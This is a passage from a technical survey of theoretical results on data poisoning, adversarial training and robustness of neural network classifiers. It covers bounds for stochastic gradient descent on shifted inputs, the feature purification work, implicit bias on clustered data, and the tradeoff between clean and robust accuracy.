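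With d = 5, β = 3 and n = 10,000 examples, the stopping time is about 150, where time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The lower bound for long training applies only after time n^(1+6/d), or about 6 × 10^8. In principle, damage could begin anywhere between these two times. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the adversarial risk of the infinite-width predictor first fell and then rose on all three data sets: one-dimensional synthetic data, five-dimensional synthetic data, and medical records of diabetes patients with ten measurements each. The risk rose sharply on the one-dimensional data and levelled off at a high value on the other two. Smoothing the predictions with random noise kept the risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the other data.

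They also trained a real network with 100,000 neurons on ten one-dimensional examples, and its adversarial loss followed the same U-shaped curve. The fully trained network had sharp peaks at the noisy training points, while the early-stopped one stayed close to the true function. The theory applies to finite-width networks only if the trained network stays close to its infinite-width limit, and the bound on the difference shrinks only as m^(−1/12)·√(ln m). Ignoring constants, this bound is still about 0.5 at a width of 10^12. Networks of ordinary width can also leave the tangent-kernel regime and learn new features, and analyzing them requires a different coupling.

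## Stochastic gradient descent on perturbed training inputs

Kohler and Mehnert's theorem covers small alterations of the training inputs, but only for a network that exactly minimises the loss on the altered sample. Wang and colleagues analysed stochastic gradient descent, which is how people train networks in practice. Their adversary shifts each training input x_i by δ_i once, before training, and the trained network is then evaluated on clean inputs. B is the length of the largest shift, and S is the sum of the lengths of all n shifts.

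### From shifted inputs to wrong gradients

Suppose a linear predictor w·x has weights of length at most D and inputs of length at most b, and its loss ℓ(y·w·x) is convex, with a slope that is at most λ in magnitude and changes at a rate of at most α. By the bound in the first section, shifting an input by δ changes the gradient by at most κ‖δ‖, where κ = αDb + λ. The gradient is ℓ′(y·w·x)·y·x, so the first term of κ comes from the change in ℓ′ and the second from the change in x. For the logistic loss, α is ¼ and λ is 1, so κ is 1.25 when D and b are both 1.

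Training on shifted inputs is thus like training on clean inputs with slightly wrong gradients. Write the gradient at step t as g_t + ζ_t, where g_t is the clean gradient and ζ_t the error. Let F(w) be the expected loss on clean inputs and w* the weights of length at most D that minimise it. The analysis assumes that g_t, given the current weights w_t, equals the gradient of F on average. Let G be a bound on the root mean square length of g_t, and B′ a bound on the length of every ζ_t. If a step of size η takes the weights outside the ball of radius D, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest point in it. The regret argument for adversarial training then applies again, with one new term, ζ_t·(w_t − w*). Two points of the ball are at most 2D apart, so this term adds at most 2D‖ζ_t‖ to the regret at each step. With η = D/((G + B′)√T), the average w̄ of the weights over the run satisfies

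E[F(w̄)] − F(w*) ≤ 5D(G + B′)/(2√T) + 2D·(‖ζ_1‖ + … + ‖ζ_T‖)/T.

The first term is the usual bound for stochastic gradient descent, with B′ added to G. If D = 1, G + B′ = 2 and T = 10,000, the first term is 0.05. A total gradient error of 100 adds 0.02, and a total of 1,000 adds 0.2.

If the algorithm passes over the sample once, T equals n and the second term is at most 2DκS/n, where S/n is the average input shift. With κ = 1.25, this limit is 0.02 when the average shift is 0.008. Poisoning does not change the order of the bound as long as S grows no faster than √n, which for 10,000 examples allows an average shift of about 0.01.

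For shifted inputs, we can get a slightly better bound by comparing losses instead of gradients. We apply the same argument to the losses on the shifted examples, then replace these with the clean losses at w_t and at w*. Each replacement changes the loss by at most λD‖δ_t‖, so the second term becomes 2DλS/n and no longer depends on α. The proof for networks also compares losses. The gradient version, however, covers any corruption of the gradients, whatever its cause.

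The assumption about g_t can fail when the adversary sees the whole sample in advance. The adversary can then choose early shifts based on later examples, so the weights at step t already depend on the clean example used at that step, which can make g_t biased. One remedy is to draw examples at random from the altered sample. The theorem then applies to the average loss on the clean sample, and a Rademacher bound extends it to new inputs by adding a term of order λDb/√n.

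### The matching lower bound

Wang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. For some convex function F of one weight between −1 and 1, any algorithm that sees only T perturbed gradients has an excess loss of at least a constant times

1/√T + (‖ζ_1‖ + … + ‖ζ_T‖)/T.

A small example explains the second term. Let F(w) be either c·w or −c·w for w in [−1, 1], so that the true gradient is either c or −c. The adversary adds the opposite number to each gradient, so the learner sees only zeros in both cases. If the learner answers w, its excess loss is c(1 + w) in the first case and c(1 − w) in the second. These losses add up to 2c, so at least one of them is c or more, and c equals the average gradient error. The 1/√T term remains without an adversary, because the learner cannot detect a slope much smaller than 1/√T from T noisy gradients.

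An adversary who can only shift inputs can do the same. Suppose each input is a single number, and the clean inputs either all equal c times their labels or all equal −c times their labels. If the adversary moves every input to 0, the learner cannot tell which case holds, and if it guesses wrong, it misclassifies every clean input. Yet for small c, always outputting 0 has an excess logistic loss of only about c/2. A small excess loss therefore does not ensure a small error rate when the clean inputs lie close to the boundary, so a theorem about the error rate must assume some margin.

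### A margin for two-layer networks

The network is the one from the first section, with m ReLU neurons, fixed random outer signs and standard normal initial weights. Stochastic gradient descent trains it on the logistic loss in one pass over the data. All clean inputs have length 1, and the proof works in the tangent-kernel regime.

The margin assumption comes from earlier work on clean data, including that of Ji and Telgarsky in 2019. Let z be a standard normal vector, which stands for the starting weights of one neuron. Suppose there is a rule v that assigns to every z a vector of length at most 1, such that for almost every example (x, y)

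y · E[v(z)·x, counted only when z·x ≥ 0] ≥ γ.

The vector v(z) is the direction in which to move the neuron. Moving each neuron by v(z)/√m, with the sign of its outer weight, raises the score of the correct label by about γ on every example, and the combined movement has length at most 1. Since a neuron is active at half of all starting weights, γ can't exceed ½. If a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes and every input is at least ρ from it, moving all neurons perpendicular to the hyperplane gives γ = ρ/2. γ can also be positive when no hyperplane separates the classes.

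### The width window

The first theorem allows large shifts to individual inputs but only a small total. Up to constants and logarithms, it requires that

- no input moves by more than γ/√d;
- the width m is at least 1/γ⁸;
- the width m is at most n/(γ⁴S²).

With high probability, the clean error, averaged over the networks that training passes through, is then at most of order 1/(γ²√n).

A suitable width exists only if the floor is below the ceiling. This means 1/γ⁸ ≤ n/(γ⁴S²), or

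S ≤ γ²√n.

The total shift may therefore grow like √n, as in the linear case, but it is now multiplied by γ², which can be very small. Take γ = 0.1 and a million examples. The minimum width is then 10^8 neurons. The maximum width is 10^10 for a total shift of 1, but it falls to 10^8 for a total shift of 10, where it equals the minimum. With d = 1,000, a single input may move by at most about 0.003, so the adversary could reach a total shift of 10 by moving about 3,200 of the million inputs as far as allowed.

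The error bound is weak at this size. Its logarithmic factor is about 52 at 99% confidence, so even with a constant of 1, the bound is 5.2, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The bound falls to 0.13 at ten billion examples.

### Why width hurts in the proof

The proof has three steps. First, it bounds the clean error by the clean logistic loss. At a misclassified example, the slope of the logistic loss is at least ½ in absolute value, and the slope never exceeds the loss. The average clean error is therefore at most a constant times the average clean loss at the examples as training reaches them, plus a small sampling term. (This step uses a martingale argument, which needs the current weights to be independent of the next clean example. An adversary who plans early shifts around later examples can break this independence, just as in the linear case.)

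Next, the proof replaces each clean loss with the loss at the shifted copy. The output is 1/√m times a sum over m neurons. A neuron's weight vector has length about √d, so a shift δ_i changes the neuron's value by at most about √d·‖δ_i‖. If all m changes pointed the same way, the output would change by

m · √d·‖δ_i‖ / √m = √(md)·‖δ_i‖.

The third step bounds the losses on the shifted examples with a regret argument like the one for adversarial training. Some weights at a distance of about (ln n)/γ from the initial weights fit all the shifted examples well. Dividing the square of this distance by the product of the number of steps and the step size, where the step size is about 1/√n, gives a bound of order (ln n)²/(γ²√n).

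The swap in the second step adds √(md)·S/n on average. Keeping this below 1/(γ²√n) requires m ≤ n/(γ⁴S²d). Wang and colleagues' main statement gives the same upper bound on m, but without the factor d. Including d would limit the total shift to γ²√(n/d), which is only 0.3 in the example.

The estimate √(md) is very pessimistic. In the first section's example, with d = 1,000 and m = 100,000, it is 10,000, while a typical slope is 22. The outer signs are random, so the changes in different neurons mostly cancel. This adversary also doesn't know the starting weights, and a shift chosen without knowing them typically changes the starting output by only about 0.7·‖δ_i‖, whatever the width. A proof that used the adversary's ignorance of the starting weights throughout training would have to track how the weights come to depend on the shifts, but it might not need a ceiling. Wang and colleagues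 leave open whether very wide networks must fail.

### Small shifts to every input

In the second regime, the adversary may shift every input, but only slightly. The width must again be at least about 1/γ⁸, and, up to logarithmic factors, no shift may be longer than about 1/√(md) or γ/√d. The average clean error is then at most of order 1/(γ²n), a bound that falls much faster with n than the one in the first regime.

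The proof can use a larger step size here because the swap of losses costs only a constant factor. Let z and z̃ be the scores of the correct label at the clean and shifted inputs. By convexity,

ℓ(z) − ℓ(z̃) ≤ |ℓ′(z)|·|z − z̃| ≤ ℓ(z)·|z − z̃|.

If √(md)·B is small enough to keep |z − z̃| below ½, the clean loss is at most twice the loss at the shifted copy. An example that the network already classifies with high confidence has a tiny loss, so the shift can add only a tiny amount.

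In the second regime, with γ = 0.1, d = 1,000 and the smallest permitted width of 10^8, each input may move by about 0.000003. Over a million examples this adds up to 3.2, less than the first regime's 10. The second regime allows a larger total only when n exceeds d/γ⁴, which is ten million here. Its error bound at a million examples is 0.005 before constants, while the first regime's is 5.2, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The limit on B also falls as the network gets wider, so a given B again sets a maximum width m.

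The third regime in the paper covers random label flips, at a rate of order 1/√n up to factors of γ and logarithms.

### Experiments on width

In 2021 Wang and colleagues tested the effect of width, from 10 to 100,000, with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. To make the poisoned data, they trained a model on clean images, moved each image along a gradient that made the model less accurate, and scaled the result back to fit a limit on S or on B.

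The attack maximised −ln(1 + e^z) for a score z, because the ordinary loss uses much of the budget on images that the model already gets wrong. The slope of this function is steep where the model is right and vanishes where the model is badly wrong, so the attack concentrates on images whose classification it can still change.

After training on clean images, test accuracy rose steadily with width. After training on poisoned images, it rose, levelled off and then fell, in all three regimes and on both datasets. We can't use the theorem to locate that peak, because its lower bound of 1/γ⁸ is below 100,000 only if γ is at least 0.24, and convolutional networks on ten classes do not satisfy its assumptions. The fall may also depend on how the attack and the training settings interact with width.

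For linear models on MNIST, the results followed the theory more closely. The sample size n ranged from 500 to 60,000, and the total shift was C√n, with C between 50 and 500. Excess loss and excess error were both smaller for larger samples and smaller C. The curves changed qualitatively near C = 250. With 60,000 images, that value allows an average shift of about 1 per image, so the term S/n no longer gives a useful bound.

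### When a constant fraction of the inputs move

If an adversary shifts a fixed fraction q of the inputs by a fixed length, S grows in proportion to n, so the second term of the linear bound stays constant as n grows. Wang, Wang and Chen (2026) used simulated data in *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting* to show that some learners do stop improving in this case.

The inputs have one informative coordinate, with mean 2 times the label and variance 1, and 32 coordinates of pure noise with standard deviation 0.15. In the main contaminated setting, each training input has a 5% chance of being shifted by 6 times the label in every noise coordinate. This shift is 40 standard deviations in each coordinate and has a Euclidean length of 34. The test inputs come from the uncorrupted distribution, but an adversary may move each one by up to 0.25.

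One learner averages the vectors y_i·x_i and scales the average to length 1 to get its weights. The shifts add 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 to each noise coordinate of the average, and more data does not reduce this. In the limit of infinite data, the weight on the informative coordinate is only 0.76, and the error under the test attack is 4.9%, compared with the best possible 4.0%.

The other learner minimises the ramp loss from the first section, which never exceeds 1. A shifted input can change the average ramp loss by at most 1/n, however far it moves. The excess risks, averaged over 100 data sets for each sample size, were:

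| Training examples | Signed mean | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.00895 | 0.000067 |
| 8,192 | 0.00841 | 0.000044 |
| 32,768 | 0.00850 | 0.000039 |

Most of the signed mean's excess risk comes from the test attack. Without an attack, the same Gaussian formula gives a clean excess risk of only about 0.0009, because the noise coordinates vary so little that misplaced weight on them adds little error on unperturbed inputs.

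When the shifts had random signs unrelated to the label, they no longer biased the average, but they still raised the variance of each noise coordinate from 0.02 to 1.8. At 8,192 examples, the ramp loss had 37% of the signed mean's excess risk. With uncorrupted training data, it had 29 times the signed mean's excess risk. Only the roughly 19% of examples on the sloping part of the ramp influence the fit, so the method leaves much of a clean sample unused.

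Wang, Wang and Chen do not claim that the excess for the ramp loss goes to zero under contamination. The ramp loss is not convex, so the guarantee for stochastic gradient descent doesn't apply to it, and they searched for a minimum from 12 starting points.

### Discarding the worst-fitting examples

A learner can also keep a convex loss and throw out suspicious examples. *Iterative Thresholding for Non-Linear Learning in the Strong ǫ-Contamination Model* (Rathnashyam and Gittens, 2024) studies this method for a single neuron. The labels are φ(w*·x) plus normal noise of standard deviation ν, where φ is a sigmoid, leaky ReLU or ReLU. An adversary inspects all the examples and changes the inputs and labels of a fraction q of them. At every step, the learner computes its squared error on each example, keeps the fraction 1 − q with the smallest errors, and takes a gradient step on those.

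The proof relies on the learner keeping as many examples as there are clean ones, which means it discards one clean example for every corrupted one it keeps. Because it keeps the examples with the smallest errors, the corrupted ones it keeps have a total squared error no greater than that of the discarded clean ones. This limits their effect on the weights, and the limit tightens as w approaches w*. Each step then shrinks the distance to w* by a constant factor and adds a small fixed error.

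The final distance to w* is at most of order ν·√(q·ln(1/q)), plus a term that grows with the length of the corrupted inputs. For q = 5%, √(q·ln(1/q)) is 0.39. For linear regression with well-behaved corrupted inputs, the order improves to ν·q·ln(1/q), or 0.15ν. More data does not remove either error, but both vanish if the labels have no noise. Overestimating q does not change the order of the guarantee. The ReLU neuron needs a random start, which succeeds with a probability a little below one half, so the learner may have to restart and use clean test data to choose between the results.

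The length of the corrupted inputs matters. For example, suppose y = 2x exactly, x is standard normal, and the adversary moves the inputs of the 5% of examples with x nearest to 1 to −3. Least squares then gives a slope of 1.14. Thresholded gradient descent, starting at 0 with small steps, at first discards clean examples with large labels, but the slope still rises. Once the slope passes about 0.4, the shifted examples begin to have the largest errors, the learner discards them, and the slope converges to 2.

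If the adversary moves the same inputs to −10, they keep the slope near 0.06, where their errors are still too small for the learner to discard them. Least squares does slightly better, with a slope of 0.15. The theorems exclude such cases by requiring a smaller q when the corrupted inputs can have larger norms.

*Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* extends robust recovery to other functions of w·x. The 2026 paper allows a constant fraction of corrupted inputs and labels, noise with heavier tails than the normal distribution, and functions such as GeLU and Swish, which dip before they rise. Both results concern a single direction w. Rathnashyam and Gittens leave sums of neurons, and therefore networks with a hidden layer, to future work.

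For classification, *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans et al., 2025) repeatedly filters the training set, fits a polynomial to the remaining examples and thresholds it. For some function classes, its guarantee holds even when the adversary adds more examples than the clean sample contains. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) runs such a filter inside an online convex optimisation loop. It achieves an error of at most q + ε, where q is the corrupted fraction and ε can be made small. No efficient algorithm had achieved this before, even for linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs. These methods differ considerably from ordinary network training.

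### Adversarial training and exact certificates

Adversarial training gives a guarantee for networks that does not depend on S. Suppose no shift is longer than B. Each clean input then lies within B of its altered copy, so its loss is at most the largest loss within B of that copy. Averaging over the sample gives

clean training loss ≤ adversarial training loss on the altered inputs, with radius B.

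This holds for any network and any loss, including the 0-1 loss. An ordinary generalisation bound then extends it to the clean risk R_0. The learner must know B, and the bound is useful only if the network can fit the altered inputs robustly, which is impossible where the adversary has moved inputs from different classes to within 2B of each other.

If the network must also resist attacks at test time, its adversarial risk on new inputs matters. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) bounds the gap between this risk and the adversarial training loss for stochastic gradient descent. The bound depends on the data distribution and the starting weights, unlike the earlier stability bounds, so it can reflect how poisoning changes the gap. It assumes smoothness conditions that would have to be reformulated for ReLU networks.

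*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) computes the effect of poisoning on one training run instead of deriving a general bound. If the starting weights, the order of the examples and the step sizes are fixed, the trained network is a deterministic function of the training data. The method writes every gradient update of a ReLU network as constraints in an optimisation problem, and a solver searches all permitted alterations of the data for the most harmful one. The certificate needs no margin assumption or minimum width, but the optimisation problem grows with every training step. Because the starting weights are fixed, the adversary can also exploit the learner's random choices, which it cannot do in Wang and colleagues' setting.

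## Networks that learn features: clean training against adversarial training

In the tangent-kernel regime, a network's random features stay fixed, and training changes only how much each one contributes to the output. Tangent-kernel theory therefore cannot explain what adversarial training changes inside an ordinary network, whose neurons learn to respond to patterns in the data. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li study this question using a model in which clean training finds nearly the right features but leaves a small flaw in each, and adversarial training removes the flaw.

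### A model with sparse features

Each input is a combination of d perpendicular unit vectors u_1, …, u_d, which are the true features:

x = z_1·u_1 + … + z_d·u_d + noise.

The coefficients z_j are independent and symmetric around zero. In each input, only about k of them are nonzero, where k is below √d, and most of these have a size of about 1/√k. The label is the sign of c_1·z_1 + … + c_d·z_d, where the c_j are fixed numbers of similar size. The noise may have a larger norm than the signal.

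Without noise, a linear classifier that computes this sum is always right on clean inputs, but an adversary can change the sum a lot by moving every coefficient a little. If d = 10,000, k = 40 and every c_j = 1, the sum has a typical size of 1. Shifting each coefficient by 0.0002 changes the sum by 2, and the whole shift has a length of only 0.02. If the classifier instead ignores every coefficient smaller than half of 1/√k, small changes to the 9,960 inactive coefficients have no effect, and changing the sum by 2 takes a shift of length about 0.26. In general, the linear classifier fails at a radius of order 1/√d, while the thresholded one withstands shifts of almost 1/√k, which is the best possible order.

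A ReLU network can apply such a threshold. Allen-Zhu and Li use

f(x) = Σ [max(0, w_s·x + ρ_s − b) − max(0, −w_s·x + ρ_s − b)], summed over the neurons s.

A neuron responds only when |w_s·x| exceeds the threshold b, apart from the effect of the small random noise ρ_s, which smooths the kinks. Gradient descent trains the vectors w_s on the logistic loss with a penalty on large weights, first on clean inputs and then on perturbed ones. The threshold follows a fixed schedule instead of being trained, and stops just below 1/√k.

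### How clean training leaves a flaw

The weights start tiny and random, and a few neurons happen to point slightly more than usual towards one feature. With slightly more than d neurons, every feature has at least one such neuron. The neuron's component along that feature grows faster than its other components and dominates them while accuracy is still near 50%. The activation patterns change almost completely during this phase, which cannot happen in the tangent-kernel regime.

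The loss then falls, and a second component builds up in each neuron. Ignoring constants, the weights of a typical successful neuron end up proportional to

u_j + (k/d)·(c_1·u_1 + … + c_d·u_d).

Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture because it contains a little of every feature. Gradient descent produces this mixture. By definition, an input's label has the same sign as the input's component along c_1·u_1 + … + c_d·u_d, so every example that activates a neuron pushes that neuron's weights further in this direction. The mixture would build up even if training started from the pure features.

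In the example with d = 10,000 and k = 40, each coefficient of the mixture is 0.004. On a clean input, the mixture adds about 0.004 to w_s·x, whereas a feature that is present adds 0.16. With one neuron per feature, about 40 neurons are active, so the mixture changes the output by about 0.16 in total, in favour of the correct label. Shifting the input by 0.001 along every feature, against the label, gives a perturbation of length 0.1. It changes w_s·x by 10,000 × 0.004 × 0.001 = 0.04 in every neuron, so the 40 active neurons together change the output by 1.6, compared with a typical output size of about 0.5.

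The output of a network with pure features would change by only 0.04 under the same shift. An adversary can change it more by concentrating the shift on the 40 active features, but a shift of length 0.1 changes the output by at most about 0.1 × √40 = 0.63.

### The theorems on clean and adversarial accuracy

For general d and k, a shift of length r along the mixture changes the output by about k²·r/√d. Up to very small powers of d, and for large enough d, *Feature Purification* proves that

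- after clean training, clean accuracy tends to 100%, but for k above d^(1/3), accuracy under a Euclidean attack of radius √d/k² tends to zero;
- after further adversarial training, for k below d^0.4, accuracy tends to 100% under any attack of radius 1/√k.

The number of training examples need only be polynomial in d. More data would not help clean training, because the first result holds even with unlimited examples and very long training. The harmful direction is the same for every network trained this way, which would explain why perturbations made for one network often work on another. During adversarial training, the sum of the squared weight changes is a vanishing fraction of the sum of the squared weights.

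For max-norm attacks, the corresponding radii are 1/k² and 1/k^1.75, if the feature vectors are not spread over too many input coordinates. In both norms, the ratio between the two radii is at most about d^0.1 for the permitted values of k. This bound is about 2.5 at d = 10,000 and reaches 10 only at d = 10 billion. The theorems identify a mechanism, but the advantage they prove for adversarial training is small at ordinary dimensions.

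### The robust coupling lemma

To prove that adversarial training removes the mixture, Allen-Zhu and Li split each neuron's weights into w_s = g_s + v_s, where g_s contains the neuron's few large features and stays fixed, and v_s is the remainder, including the mixture. They then compare the network with a simpler one that receives the perturbed input x + δ but whose neurons are active exactly when the corresponding real neurons are active at the clean input x. This differs from the frozen-pattern network in the tangent-kernel proofs, whose patterns came from the starting weights. With the pattern fixed, the comparison network's output is linear in the remainders v_s and also in δ.

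The two networks' outputs at x + δ differ only because of neurons that switch on or off between x and x + δ. For a neuron to switch, w_s·x + ρ_s must lie within |w_s·δ| of the threshold. Since ρ_s is normal with some standard deviation σ_ρ, the probability of this is at most of order |w_s·δ|/σ_ρ. If the neuron does switch, its contributions to the two outputs differ by at most |w_s·δ|. The expected difference is therefore at most of order

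(w_s·δ)²/σ_ρ.

Doubling the perturbation doubles both the chance of a switch and the size of its effect, so the error grows with the square of the perturbation size.

The adversary may choose δ after seeing x and the weights, but without seeing the noise ρ_s. If it knew the noise, it could aim δ at the neurons that happened to be close to their thresholds, and the probability estimate would fail.

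The features are perpendicular and each belongs to only a few neurons, so the squares (g_s·δ)² add up to about r² over the whole network, however many neurons there are. With the remainders included, the total error is at most about r²·(√k + k^3.5/d). At r = 1/√k, the second term is k^2.5/d, which is small only if k is below d^0.4.

The proof also needs a bound for the comparison network with all remainders set to zero. About k neurons are active, so δ changes its output by at most about √k·r. For r well below 1/√k, this network therefore does nearly as well on perturbed inputs as the clean-trained network does on clean ones. The loss is convex in the remainders, so the regret argument from the tangent-kernel proofs applies again. On average over the run, the adversarial loss is nearly as low as the clean loss was at the end of clean training. (The printed proof treats the gradients of the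 real and comparison networks as equal. This holds exactly only if the comparison network takes its pattern from x + δ, so the proof needs a further estimate for neurons that switch.)

Linearity in δ also explains why a simple attack is enough for training. The fast gradient method moves the input once, by the full radius, in the direction that most reduces the correct score to first order. For a linear function, this is the worst perturbation of that radius, so training against it protects the network against every other attack of the same radius.

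### A lower bound for simpler models

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that tangent-kernel models cannot achieve comparable robustness on very sparse data. When there is no noise and a linear classifier could separate the clean classes perfectly, a max-norm attack of radius d^(−c), for some small constant c, still causes an error of nearly 50% or more in every tangent-kernel model with polynomially many neurons. The same is true of polynomials of any fixed degree. Such functions cannot be insensitive to small coefficients and still respond properly to larger ones.

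In the proof, a little random smoothing makes the model close to a polynomial. The adversary can then find one perturbation δ that gives z + δ and −z + δ the same prediction for almost every input z. But z and −z have opposite labels, so one of the two predictions is wrong.

This theorem is far from any practical case. Its proof requires c to be below 1/200,000, so a radius of 0.1 corresponds to an input dimension of more than 10^200,000. The adversarially trained network withstands an attack larger than d^(−c) only if k is a very small power of d, whereas the theorem on the failure of clean training requires k to be above d^(1/3). The two results therefore concern very different data.

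### Evidence from image networks

In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, a cleanly trained ResNet-34 correctly classified 93.9% of clean images and none under a max-norm attack of radius 8/255. Adversarial training from random weights gave 71.6% accuracy on clean images and 45.7% under attack. Adversarial training from the clean-trained weights gave 73.7% on clean images and 46.0% under attack. Later methods reached much higher accuracy under attack.

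Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much adversarial training changes features. They reset one layer of a ResNet-34 and all layers above it, trained those layers on clean images, and then trained them adversarially. Most neurons in the chosen layer changed direction only slightly during adversarial training, yet accuracy under a Euclidean attack rose from 0% to over 42%. They stopped as soon as accuracy matched that of an ordinary adversarially trained network, because individual neurons may change much more in longer training. The small change in features may therefore depend partly on when they stopped.

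They also tested the assumption of sparse features. On average, about 4% of the first-layer features of an adversarially trained AlexNet were enough to reconstruct an image. Reconstructing the perturbations that fooled clean-trained networks required many more features than reconstructing those that fooled adversarially trained networks, as the theory predicts. These tests do not check whether the coefficients are independent or whether the label depends on a weighted sum of all of them.

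### Implicit bias on clustered data

In the sparse model, a network without dense mixtures would fit the clean data just as well, but gradient descent does not find it. Researchers call such a preference among solutions that fit equally well implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that implicit bias can make a two-layer ReLU network vulnerable at its own training points, even though robust networks exist. The proof assumes that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, and therefore that there are fewer examples than input coordinates.

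*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs and larger samples. The inputs come from K round Gaussian clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and all inputs in a cluster have the same label. When lengths are rescaled so that each centre has length 1, the centres are about 1.4 apart.

The training rule is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Earlier work had shown that once the average training loss falls below 1/n, the weights grow without limit. Their direction approaches that of a network satisfying the first-order conditions for the simpler problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. Frei and colleagues prove that every such network, whatever its width, classifies new clean inputs well. But if each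 label has a fixed share of the clusters, a single shift of the inputs of order 1/√K, with its sign set by the label, changes almost every prediction.

A linear classifier can become less robust as K grows. If its score is the sum of the projections of x onto all K centres, each with the sign of its label, the score is 1 or −1 at every centre. The score's gradient has length √K, so the decision boundary is only 1/√K from each centre, or 0.1 for 100 clusters. The trained ReLU networks are not linear, but they are also sensitive to all K directions at once. A network with one thresholded neuron per cluster responds to only one centre at a time, and its prediction stays the same under any shift of length up to 1/8. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, is also robust when the clusters are tight.

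The theorem requires well-separated clusters and enough examples for every cluster, about K·(ln d)² for K clusters and d input coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates and a noise length of about 0.01, the separation assumption allows up to 26 exactly perpendicular clusters. If the noise is as long as the cluster centres, even two clusters need about 1.4 million coordinates. Frei and colleagues do not prove that gradient flow reaches a training loss below 1/n.

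### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study almost the same clusters, with exactly perpendicular centres, and replace the ReLU by

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. A larger p weakens a neuron's response to inputs that point away from its weight vector.

To see the effect on training, suppose two centres have the same label and a neuron's weight vector lies between them, 40° from the first and 50° from the second. Early in training from very small weights, each centre pulls on the neuron in proportion to cos^(p−1) of its angle. With p = 1 the pulls are equal, and the neuron turns towards the average direction at 45°. With p = 3 the pulls are in the ratio 0.59 to 0.41, and their combined direction is 35° from the first centre. The neuron therefore turns towards the first centre, which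 strengthens that centre's pull further. With p = 2 the combined pull points exactly along the neuron's weight vector, so its direction doesn't change.

Min and Vidal analyse the two classifiers that these tendencies should produce. A ReLU network with one neuron along the average direction of each class fails at a perturbation radius just above 1/√K. A classifier with a neuron for every centre and a power p ≥ 2 withstands perturbations of radius up to almost 0.71, half the distance between centres. The power keeps many small responses from adding up to a large one. For example, a shift of length 0.1 spread evenly over 100 centres has an overlap of 0.01 with each. The overlaps add up to 1, but their squares add up to 0.01.

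However, it is only a conjecture that training reaches these two classifiers. Min and Vidal prove the turning effect for the early phase of training and a data set consisting of the exact centres. In simulations with 1,000 coordinates and ten clusters, the trained networks were close to the predicted ones for p = 1 and p = 3. The assumptions and results of the three models compare as follows, with constants and very small powers of d omitted:

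| | Sparse features | Clusters, ReLU | Clusters, changed activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | About k of d perpendicular features, plus noise | One of K nearly perpendicular centres, plus noise | One of K perpendicular centres, plus noise |
| Label | Sign of a weighted sum of all coefficients | Fixed for each cluster | Fixed for each cluster |
| Clean training covered by the proof | Gradient descent from tiny weights, with a scheduled threshold | Gradient flow, once the loss is below 1/n | Early phase of gradient flow from tiny weights |
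| Radius at which the clean-trained network fails | √d/k² | 1/√K | 0.71 for p ≥ 3 (conjectured) |
| Radius that a robust network withstands | 1/√k | 1/8 | 0.71 |

Min and Vidal also tested networks on real images. When a network has to tell even digits from odd ones, each digit forms a natural cluster. After centring, images of the same digit tend to be strongly correlated, while images of different digits have small or negative correlations, roughly as the theory assumes. Larger values of p made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate on clean images. The same happened when Min and Vidal merged photographs from 256 categories into ten classes and passed them through a pretrained network. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, and larger values of p also helped when the task was to recognise each digit, where the classes have no obvious clusters. The robustness gain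 on real images may therefore have a different cause from the one in the theorem.

### Feature learning and robust overfitting

Dense mixtures explain why cleanly trained networks fail under attack, but not why adversarially trained networks can resist attacks on their training images and still fail when new images are attacked. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), Li and Li ask why this happens in networks that do well on clean test images.

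A network can be accurate on clean inputs and have zero adversarial training error without being robust on new inputs. To construct one, start with a classifier that is accurate on clean inputs but not robust, and change its output within distance r of each training input to that input's label. If the classes are more than 2r apart, these changes never cause a mistake on a clean input. The adversarial training error is then zero, but the classifier is no more robust than before at new inputs far from all the training inputs. Storing the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes n·d, or about 154 million, numbers.

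This construction resembles Li and Li's explanation of robust overfitting, in which the network memorises the perturbed training examples. Mandal and colleagues say this line of work combines the complexity of the functions involved with phase transitions during training. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) cites a proof that good clean accuracy and robust overfitting occur together when the inputs consist of patches. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses how features develop during adversarial training on structured data.

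Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, attribute part of the loss of generalisation to features that are hard to learn through adversarial training. They argue that clean-trained models can help an adversarially trained one by making these features easier to learn and providing correct guidance. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results in *Feature Purification*, where starting from clean-trained weights raised clean accuracy by about two percentage points and left accuracy under attack almost unchanged.

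## Whether lower adversarial risk costs clean accuracy

Adversarially trained image classifiers have usually made more mistakes on clean images than ordinary ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 both ways. The ordinary network classified 92.2% of clean images correctly but none under a max-norm attack of radius 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 41.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 79.6%.

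Researchers disagree about the cause of the tradeoff. The distribution may allow no classifier with both low clean risk and low adversarial risk, in which case more data cannot help. Or such a classifier may exist, but training on a finite sample fails to find it.

### A strong feature and many weak ones

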